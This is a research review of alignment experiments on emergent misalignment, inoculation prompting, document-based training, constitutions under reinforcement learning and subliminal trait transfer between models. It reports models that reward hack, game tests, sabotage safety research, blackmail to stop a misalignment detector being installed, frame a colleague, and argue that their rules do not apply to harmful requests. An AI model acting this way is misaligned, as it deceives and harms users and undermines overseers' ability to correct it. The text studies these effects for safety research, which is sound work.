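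*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to express hostility towards humans in unrelated conversations. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to reduce it by putting a system prompt that elicits the unwanted behaviour before each training example, then removing the prompt before testing the model.

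In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. By default, the model learned both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

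The method also worked on emergent misalignment from three datasets, one of insecure code, one of reward hacking, and one containing only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, a prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced broad misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. If a model chooses between two languages and gives Spanish a probability of p, a Spanish example raises the score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. The prompt might raise p from 0.01 to 0.95, so 1 − p would fall from 0.99 to 0.05 and the increase in the score would be about a twentieth as large. Capitals remain surprising even with the prompt, so the model still learns them.

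A prompt can also inoculate a model, at least sometimes, by calling up an association the model learned earlier. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with one of the two prompts. "You are Bob" was about as effective as an explicit request for Spanish at preventing the model from learning to answer in Spanish, although the prompt doesn't mention languages. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

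#### Doubts about inoculation

An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted trait, but only for situations that resemble its training. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts, including one about writing secure code, still triggered broad misalignment in inoculated models. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke raise a related problem in their 2026 post *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. If every training example has an unusual prompt and no test question does, a trait may fade because the setting has changed, regardless of what the prompt said.

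Two controls make this unlikely to be the whole explanation for insecure code. One used a meaningless string as the prompt, and the other used a neutral sentence about writing code, which closely resembled an effective prompt. Both made training differ from testing, but neither prevented emergent misalignment. It remains possible that the model just ties misbehaviour more easily to a prompt that describes it.

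Tan and colleagues used only fine-tuning on examples. They mention concurrent work by Wichers and colleagues, who found that inoculation let small open models learn new capabilities without becoming less aligned. *Shallow Beliefs* describes reinforcement learning experiments that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Models that learned to exploit coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Of the remedies the team tried, the most reliable was a prompt that presented the exploits as acceptable.

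Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to replicate the result in 2026 and found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their models. *Shallow Beliefs* did find a benefit in its own custom environment. Inoculation therefore seems to work in some settings, but a developer should check that it works in theirs.

### Replacing the prompt with documents

Developers can add a prompt only to training they control, and a prompt has limited room for argument. *Shallow Beliefs* tests whether training on documents can inoculate a model in advance. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by exploiting a weakness. A system prompt told the model what kinds of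 weakness to expect.

The documents changed what the model said on every measure of belief. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking when asked directly, assumed the documents' claims in practical tasks, and kept to them more often in debate. It also judged exploits that models had produced during the reinforcement learning more favourably, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or another model's.

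To measure misalignment, the researchers averaged ten scores between 0 and 1. Eight came from simulated conversations, in which an automated auditor looked for problems such as the model deceiving the user. The ninth was how often the model tried, for example by blackmail, to stop its company from installing a system that could detect misalignment. The tenth was how often it framed a colleague for breaking the law.

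After learning to exploit the tests, the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in its four training runs. The original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. Of the 126 ways to split the nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual split gives a difference this large, so p = 1/126 (about 0.008). That is the lowest value this test can give with so few runs.

When the original model was given an inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning, it also learned to exploit the tests, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never learned to exploit them. So a sentence or two in the prompt kept the score low, which the framing that the model had accepted from documents failed to do.

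#### How much of the difference came from later training

Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning. The document-trained model already misbehaved about 90% of the time in the scenario with the detection system, while the original model almost never did. Combining this with the other nine scores gives a starting score of about 0.36 for the document-trained model and 0.24 for the original. The researchers don't know why the documents had this effect, though they note that critics consider such scenarios unrealistic.

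The table leaves out that scenario and averages the other nine scores.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to exploit the tests | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large in the document-trained model. When the researchers fixed the tests so that exploits no longer worked, reinforcement learning raised that model only to 0.334. Most of the increase therefore depended on learning to exploit the tests.

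The document-trained model also learned to exploit the tests sooner, usually within 10 to 15 of the 24 steps. But it probably didn't receive more training in exploiting them, because in this kind of reinforcement learning a model learns nothing more from a problem once every attempt at it succeeds. Misalignment also stopped rising when the exploit rate reached nearly 100%.

#### A belief the model may not have used

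This may be because the model held the belief but didn't use it while learning. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues found that their models reported what a grader would reward but didn't always act on it. An inoculation prompt avoids this problem because it is in the model's context during every attempt, whereas the model has to recall what it read in documents.

The experiment with Bob suggests a way to test this. The documents describe an invented framework called the Cooperative Debugging Paradigm. A researcher could mention this name in the system prompt during reinforcement learning, without saying that exploits are acceptable. If the name reduced misalignment in the document-trained model but not in the original, the document-trained model had the belief but needed a reminder of it. If the name had no effect, the belief was probably shallow. A reminder might not be enough, though, because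 one of the two inoculation prompts worked unreliably on the document-trained model.

The model may also have learned a slightly different lesson from the documents than the one the researchers needed. In the researchers' printed example, a good AI system finds a loophole and tells its developers about it, while dangerous systems exploit loopholes silently. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for passing the tests but not for reporting how it passed them. A model that took the documents seriously could conclude that its own behaviour was dangerous.

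The model's favourable judgments of exploits from its training count against this explanation. But those judgments are also views the model states, and that kind of evidence is in doubt. The researchers agree that documents about the specific exploits might have worked better. A clearer test would use documents in which developers approve of an exploit whether or not the model reports it.

### Adding an association and overriding one

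Documents did steer later learning in a second experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that exploit loopholes tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. They trained Llama on these documents and then on the same exploitable coding problems.

After training with both the documents and reinforcement learning, the model gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to moral questions much more often. Neither had much effect alone. Researchers looked for the same kind of interaction in the cheese experiment, where documents gave a model a reason for preferences it learned later.

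The researchers think the two experiments had different results because of what the model already associated with reward hacking. Llama did not strongly associate exploiting tests with consequentialism, so the documents could add that link. But pretraining had presumably taught it to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and the documents were too weak to override that. They may even have strengthened the association by adding so much more text about reward hacking to the training data.

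The researchers acknowledge that this distinction is a simplification. The first set of documents also tried to add an association between reward hacking and helpfulness. The two experiments measured success differently, and a shift in the reasons a model gives for moral judgments may be easier to produce than a reduction in blackmail and deception.

Still, the contrast is informative because the model, coding problems and training method were the same. It shows that a model can pass the usual tests of belief in two cases but generalise as the documents suggest in only one. A tester who wants to know how a model will develop should therefore train it further and measure the result, instead of relying on more probing questions.

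### When later training agrees with the lesson or ignores it

Kutasov and colleagues had more encouraging results. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model before reinforcement learning:

1. The first trained only on general chat and agent transcripts.
2. The second trained on documents about Claude's constitution and then on the same transcripts.
3. The third trained on the documents and then on high-quality chats about avoiding harm.
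4. The fourth trained on the documents and then on chats about its own values and beliefs.

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues tested them throughout on agentic misalignment, adherence to the constitution and a broader automated assessment. The versions that started out more aligned kept their lead on all three. They showed more admirable behaviour as well as less harmful behaviour.

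The first two versions are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the documents. But the later training rewarded much the same conduct that the constitution recommends, so it did little to push the models away from what they had learned. In a related run on a similar model, training focused on alignment lowered agentic misalignment only slightly, and the effect soon levelled off. One version could therefore keep its lead on the agentic misalignment test partly because the later training did little to help the others catch up.

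Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, so their result is compatible with the one in *Shallow Beliefs*.

#### Training that has nothing to do with the lesson

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) introduced their documents much earlier, by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. More text about misaligned AIs made the models more misaligned, while more text about aligned AIs reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Training the models as assistants afterward weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

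OpenAI's midtraining study, described earlier, used documents from the same project, but with a larger model and much more reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning covered maths, coding and reasoning questions. The documents about aligned AIs and those about misaligned AIs each came to about 340 million tokens.

The documents had a lasting effect on how the models answered multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents. The copy trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the best answers, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs chose the worst, and the copy trained without the documents fell in between. The differences were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' models, and even smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less like the documents.

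The ranking did not hold on tests less closely related to the documents. On a chat benchmark about concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better than the copy trained on documents about aligned ones. On agentic tests, the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs did best at avoiding collusion and falsified logs but worst at checking long documents. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on these tests than either set of documents.

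Reinforcement learning may have erased a value here, but the same pattern would appear if the model had learned only how AIs behave in a certain kind of story. Such a model would do well on questions about those stories and gain little elsewhere. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by running the distant tests both before and after reinforcement learning. If the documents had no effect on those tests before reinforcement learning, there was nothing for it to erase.

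### When later training rewards the opposite

A harder test is to reward a model for breaking the rules it has learned. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They first taught it a constitution with five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They trained it on synthetic documents, then on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which a judge scored its answers against the constitution.

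The next experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests came in a particular disguise. The original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of new requests in that disguise before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models with a constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and roughly caught up after 120. They still reached 65% when the judge also kept rewarding them for following the constitution on other requests.

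Training on the constitution slowed the change but didn't prevent it. The constitution's rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the slower change, because a model trained on a version without that rule changed about as slowly.

The models with a constitution argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was small. The original model did so for only 34%. So the constitution was still affecting what the models wrote, even though it no longer restrained them. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, since the arguments lead to the conclusion that training had rewarded.

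Putting the constitution back into the prompt, or starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of it, didn't bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. By the reminder test, this suggests that inattention to the relevant rules isn't the main explanation. The models may have come to believe that their rules are narrower than they are, or to care less about following them.

#### What lasted elsewhere

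Khursheed and colleagues also trained models on coding environments that rewarded exploits. On one set of new coding problems, the original model's rate of exploiting tests rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to exploit tests. Adding ordinary conversations that rewarded following the constitution, including its rule against gaming evaluations, did not change this.

But on written tasks unlike the coding problems, such as a thank-you note graded by counting certain words, the models with a constitution cheated about half as often as the original. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on an honesty test, while those with a constitution barely changed. What the models had learned therefore survived best in situations the new rewards didn't cover.

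A lesson can also fade when further training doesn't reward going against it. The constitution included preferences for certain cheeses and for American products and interests. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened, even in training that didn't reward breaking a rule.

This matters for another comparison, of three versions of the constitution. One gave the rules without reasons, and another said they applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from support for America, saying, for instance, that the assistant avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. Khursheed and colleagues found no consistent difference in how well the three held up.

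This is evidence against the idea that any reason, good or bad, will make a rule last. It is weaker evidence about whether good reasons do, because the value meant to support the rules often wore away during training. A fairer comparison would derive the rules from a value the model already has and keeps during training, such as concern for users' welfare. Each constitution also had only one initial training run, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

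An earlier paper by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), bears more directly on documents. It concerns training a model to comply with every request, which can make it misbehave more broadly. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, training on documents and example conversations based on a constitution reduced this effect, but no more than the conversations alone did. In certain contexts, models trained on both misbehaved more than those trained only on the conversations.

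### What could explain the disagreement

The amount of text alone doesn't predict which lessons last. *Shallow Beliefs* used about 200 million tokens of documents, which is tiny compared with pretraining, and its researchers consider this their most important limitation. But OpenAI used more and found little effect on most tests, while 59 million tokens were enough to link reward hacking with consequentialism. The amount may matter mainly when the documents have to compete with a lot of earlier text, as they did in the attempt at inoculation.

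The training method could matter too. *Shallow Beliefs* and Khursheed and colleagues trained *adapters*, small sets of added weights, and left the model's original weights unchanged. Training adapters may change what a model says more easily than it changes the associations the model formed in pretraining. The successful experiment on consequentialism also used adapters, so they don't always prevent documents from affecting later learning. Repeating the failed inoculation while training all the weights would show whether using adapters caused the failure.

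Whether later training rewarded harmlessness or its opposite probably explains most of the difference between Kutasov and colleagues' results and those of Khursheed and colleagues, who suggest this explanation. A lesson about harmlessness survives training that rewards harmlessness, but training that rewards the opposite removes it where the reward applies. This doesn't explain the results in *Shallow Beliefs*, where the model was rewarded for something the documents endorsed and never for blackmail or framing a colleague.

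That leaves the strength of the earlier association, which fits the results well but hasn't yet been tested as an explanation. *Shallow Beliefs* compared only two associations and proposed the distinction to explain what it found. Kutasov and colleagues' stories about good AIs also seem to have overridden earlier expectations, which Claude had probably picked up from science fiction.

A researcher could test the explanation by measuring how much each of several traits changes when an untreated model learns to exploit tests. The researcher would then write an equal-sized set of documents for each trait, denying that exploits are linked to it. If strong associations are the obstacle, the documents should work for the traits that changed least and fail for those that changed most.

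None of these studies trains a model on critiques of its own answers and then tests it after further training of a different kind. The sales example would suit such a test. One copy of the model would train on corrected answers and critiques of its flattering ones, and another would train on the corrected answers alone. Reinforcement learning would then reward both copies for agreeing with wrong sales figures.

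Both copies would probably learn to agree about sales, so the researcher would measure how far the flattery spreads to other topics, such as risky investment plans or poor essays. If it spread equally far in both copies, the critiques would not have changed how the model generalises from the new rewards. If it spread less in the copy trained on critiques, the critiques would have taught that copy something that lasted, and a belief-reversal test could then show whether this was a preference or a belief about what its graders want.

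## What the wording carries besides its message

Even if the copy trained on critiques flatters less than the copy trained on corrected answers alone, the critic's reasons may not be the cause. "You agreed with the user although the figure was wrong" and "You can't even check a figure before agreeing with it" make the same objection, but the second also treats the model as incompetent, and a model that learns to write it may learn that attitude too. If the critic is a language model, its preferences can pass to another model through text that never mentions them. A corrected answer can also keep traces of the prompt that produced it, even if developers delete the prompt before training.

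### Reactions written from a belief about oneself

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested how far an outlook spreads when the training text expresses it without stating it. They started from psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and how they cope.

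GPT-4o wrote six short first-person reactions to each of a set of everyday situations, each expressing a different belief. The beliefs were that the speaker is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. Wu and colleagues then trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, each time on about 343 reactions expressing a single belief. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word naming the belief.

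The test was a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. A model's choice was the reply it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. The analysis used only the five kinds of question that the training text didn't cover. Before training, models chose the trained belief 16.7% of the time, the rate expected by chance. After training, that rate rose by 14 to 24 percentage points. On questions about attention and memory, it rose by 8 to 21 points.

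A gloomy or cheerful tone can't explain all of this. A model that had only learned to be negative would choose the three negative beliefs about equally often. But the trained belief made up 46 to 52% of the choices among beliefs with the same tone, where an equal split would give 33%. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

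The training also affected tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to factual multiple-choice questions. On questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version of a model had answered correctly without that option, the incapable version chose it about three to six times as often as the capable one (9.8% against 3.1% in one pair of Llama models). Only 4 of the incapable version's 343 training reactions contained the phrase. Because both versions were trained, part of the gap may come from the capable version answering more readily than the untrained model would.

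The same sentences had less effect on the kinds of question that training didn't cover when Wu and colleagues presented them differently. The table gives the average rise on those questions, in percentage points.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thought ("Sam thought: ...") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
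| An entry in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| An example on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Wu and colleagues think the order depends on whether the model produces the sentences as its own replies. Grammatical person doesn't explain the order, since the thought record is in the first person and spread less than Sam's thoughts did.

All these texts reacted to events and didn't judge anything the model had written, so they aren't critiques. The version with Sam is the closest to training a model to predict critiques, because in both cases the model learns to write someone else's words. That version kept at least three-quarters of the effect in all three models. A contemptuous critic's opinion of the model could plausibly spread in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

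### Belief, preference or persona

Wu and colleagues call what the models acquired a belief, meaning a pattern of responses that matches what Beck's theory predicts. By the definitions used here, the answer "I don't know" could also come from a preference. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the model, a wrong one −2, and "I don't know" 0. If the model thinks it has a 0.8 chance of being right, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so it answers. Training could make it abstain either by lowering that estimate to 0.6, which makes answering worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, or by raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 2 to 5, which makes answering worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

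A tester could distinguish lower confidence from a stronger aversion to mistakes by telling the model that it gets 80% of such questions right. If training had lowered its confidence, it should start answering again, and if training had made it more averse to mistakes, it should keep abstaining. Wu and colleagues didn't test how their models respond to contrary evidence, but they found that the incapable versions stated lower confidence than the capable ones, by 0.7 to 2.3 points on a nine-point scale. This favours a change in belief, though versions trained to feel worthless differed from their counterparts by about as much.

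Other results fit a persona better than a belief about oneself. The training prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. With an ordinary assistant prompt or no prompt, the effect fell to 44–88% of its original size. Describing the belief or the character in a prompt, without any training, reproduced 14 of 16 effects on behaviour. The models' judgements about Sam and about Jordan, who never appeared in training, also changed nearly as much as their judgements about themselves. A character with a low opinion of people in general might cause this, but a belief only about oneself wouldn't.

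The models may simply have become more likely to produce a certain kind of sentence in any situation. Wu and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting the score that each reply got after the prompt "Say something." With this correction, the rise shrank to 6.1 points and was no longer larger for the trained belief than for others of the same tone. The questionnaire is therefore weaker evidence for a belief than the factual questions are. The result doesn't refute the belief account, though, since people who think they are incapable think so in most situations.

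The answers to the questions about attention are even weaker evidence because, like the lists of features in the first section, they are only a model's reports of what it notices.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The reactions in Wu and colleagues' study at least expressed the outlook that spread, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass between models through unrelated text. They called this *subliminal learning*. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises their experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on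 their misalignment in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical reason, which applies when teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A student that takes one small training step towards the teacher's output changes its own weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

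δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore move partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, even if every prompt is about numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer holds.

Reading the data is unlikely to reveal the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more probable each token was for an owl-loving model than for a neutral one. Five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference.

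Gisler and colleagues' own experiment is closer to critiques, because it uses ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. A second copy trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gap was still 18.1 points when the sentences attacked dolphins, for example by calling them "vicious bullies". Training on the neutral model's paraphrases of those attacks didn't make dolphins any less popular, so the large effect came from the paraphrasing model's preference rather than the message.

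Paraphrasing may be a special case, since it doesn't require the student to take a view. The effect was also large for only two of the five animals tested. But the experiment shows that a critique author's preference can move the student towards one thing even when the critiques support another.

#### Whether a preference passes or only a topic

Most of these experiments used a teacher that liked something, so a student that names it more often may have acquired the liking or may just have the thing in mind. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by adding teachers that hate the thing. The untrained model named a cat as an animal it loves in 8% of answers. Students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42%, and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39%. So for cats, the training numbers mainly passed on a topic, which is closer to a change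 in attention than to a change in preference. But students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

A critic's traits can also reach a model through scores. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. The student never saw the judge's text. Its preference still moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 usable settings, compared with a run under a judge that preferred another animal. The effect was small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%.

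This affects the control suggested earlier for self-distillation, in which a second copy of the model is trained on the same scores without critiques. The scores for both copies should come from the same judge. Otherwise, a difference between them that seems to come from the critiques may come from the judges.

#### Models that don't share an origin

If the effect depended entirely on shared starting weights, using a critic from another model family would prevent it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that using a different family would mostly prevent it. They trained many students on numbers generated by teachers biased towards an animal, then counted how many students favoured that animal more than every control student did. Every row of the table except the last is for Pythia-160M, a very small model.

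| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Experiments on larger models gave similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on another Qwen model's numbers named cats in 57 to 80% of answers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers named them in a few percent. These experiments used numbers, but critiques consist of ordinary language, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites work in which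 traits passed between model families through ordinary language. Gisler and colleagues point out that the text in that work still contained associations with the trait after filtering.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect matters much in practice. They found it when they trained adapters of certain sizes, but not when they trained all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, though only in Pythia-160M. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually disappears if the test prompt differs from the training prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training system prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tests of critiques should therefore use both the training prompt and a different one. An effect that appears only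 under the training prompt may be subliminal learning.

### Correct answers from a prompt that encouraged cheating

A trait can also pass from a model to itself. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A system prompt urged it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the wrong one, and the model wrote such code 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained the model on 146 of them without the system prompt. The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. A copy cheated less after training on honest solutions with the system prompt left in.

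The solutions were honest, but half of the reasoning texts before them mentioned a test, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training strengthened this kind of reasoning along with the honest answers. By the definitions used here, that is mainly a change in attention, because the wrong test had more influence on what the model did after training.

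Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, but stayed higher than after training that kept the system prompt. Because the effect appeared in several models, they think it was not purely subliminal.

The same training data could make one model cheat more and another cheat less. Suppose both models start out cheating on half of the problems where they consider it, and training lowers that share to 30% but makes them consider cheating more often. If the first model goes from considering it on 20% of problems to 60%, its overall cheating rate rises from 10% to 18%. If the second goes from 90% to 95%, its rate falls from 45% to about 29%.

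The experiment used one kind of coding task and did not include training on the solutions without the reasoning, a comparison that Azarbal and colleagues agreed would be valuable. If cheating still rose after that training, something in the code itself would have passed on the tendency.

Training on revised answers works in much the same way, except that the deleted text is a critique instead of a system prompt. A critic might write, "Don't just tell users what they want to hear." The revised answer corrects the sales figure but may first discuss how much the user hopes to hire. A model that rarely flattered users could learn from such answers to think more about their hopes. The tester should therefore record how often the model flatters users before training, and train one copy on revisions with all discussion of users' hopes removed.

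### Controls for author, tone and framing

A tester can check for these effects by changing one property of the critiques at a time. As before, every copy of the model should learn the same corrected answers. Each control can then rule out one alternative explanation.

| Control | Result that favours the critic's reasons | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled critiques, each attached to the wrong answer | The effect disappears | The critic's tone, vocabulary and traits are enough by themselves |
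| Paraphrase by another model | The effect remains | It depends on the critic's exact wording |
| A critic from another model family, giving the same reasons | The effect remains | It depends on the critic and the model having a common origin |
| The same reasons in the third person | The effect remains | It depends on text that addresses the model or that it writes as itself |
| Neutral text of equal length | The effect doesn't appear | Any extra training in this format would have done the same |

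Researchers have already used shuffled critiques for reasoning tasks. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) kept the answers identical and compared relevant critiques, critiques of unrelated problems and one fixed sentence. On a set of school maths problems, all three versions scored between 85.5% and 85.7%, but the untrained model already scored 85.3%, so the comparison could not show whether relevance matters. A test of values needs cases that the untrained model often gets wrong. This kind of control can also suggest that the content of the reasons matters little. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports that models trained on reasoning steps unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct steps.

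Shuffling doesn't remove a general lesson that all the critiques share. If every critique in the sales example contains the argument that accuracy matters more than agreement, that argument is still there after shuffling. The tester should add a version in which the same critic writes in the same tone about another fault, such as poor formatting. If that version also reduces flattery, the critic's objections to flattery weren't needed to reduce it.

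Paraphrasing removes the critic's wording but may introduce the paraphraser's traits, as Gisler and colleagues' dolphin result shows. It's safer to use two or more paraphrasers from model families other than the student's. Even a good paraphrase will keep the critic's outlook. When Wu and colleagues trained models on only the half of the reactions that revealed the belief least, the belief still spread from the trained kind of question to the others in about the same proportion. Mixing outlooks works better. In their experiments, replacing some of the reactions with ones that expressed another belief reduced the trained belief's lead over other beliefs more than replacing them with neutral ones did. Using several critics with different temperaments should also dilute whatever is peculiar to each.

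Using a critic from another model family may not help if the model revises its own answers, because a model with the same origin as the student still writes the training text. For this control, a person or a model from another family should also write the revisions.

The third-person version could change "You agreed although the figure was wrong" to "The assistant agreed although the figure was wrong" and keep the same layout. Wu and colleagues changed the layout along with the speaker, which makes their four presentations hard to compare. Neutral text can also have an effect, since their neutral reactions raised choices of the reply expressing worth by 14 to 24 points. The experiment should therefore compare the critique-trained copy with both the neutral copy and the untrained model.

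A last control deliberately gives the critic a trait. The tester tells the critic that it loves owls, has it write the same critiques without mentioning them, and checks whether the trained model comes to favour owls. A second critic that hates owls would show whether the model picks up the critic's attitude to owls or only the topic. If the model does come to favour owls, the critic's other traits may be getting through as well. If it doesn't, the result is only mildly reassuring, because owls were the only one of Gisler and colleagues' five animals without a significant effect, and the same method worked well for dolphins.
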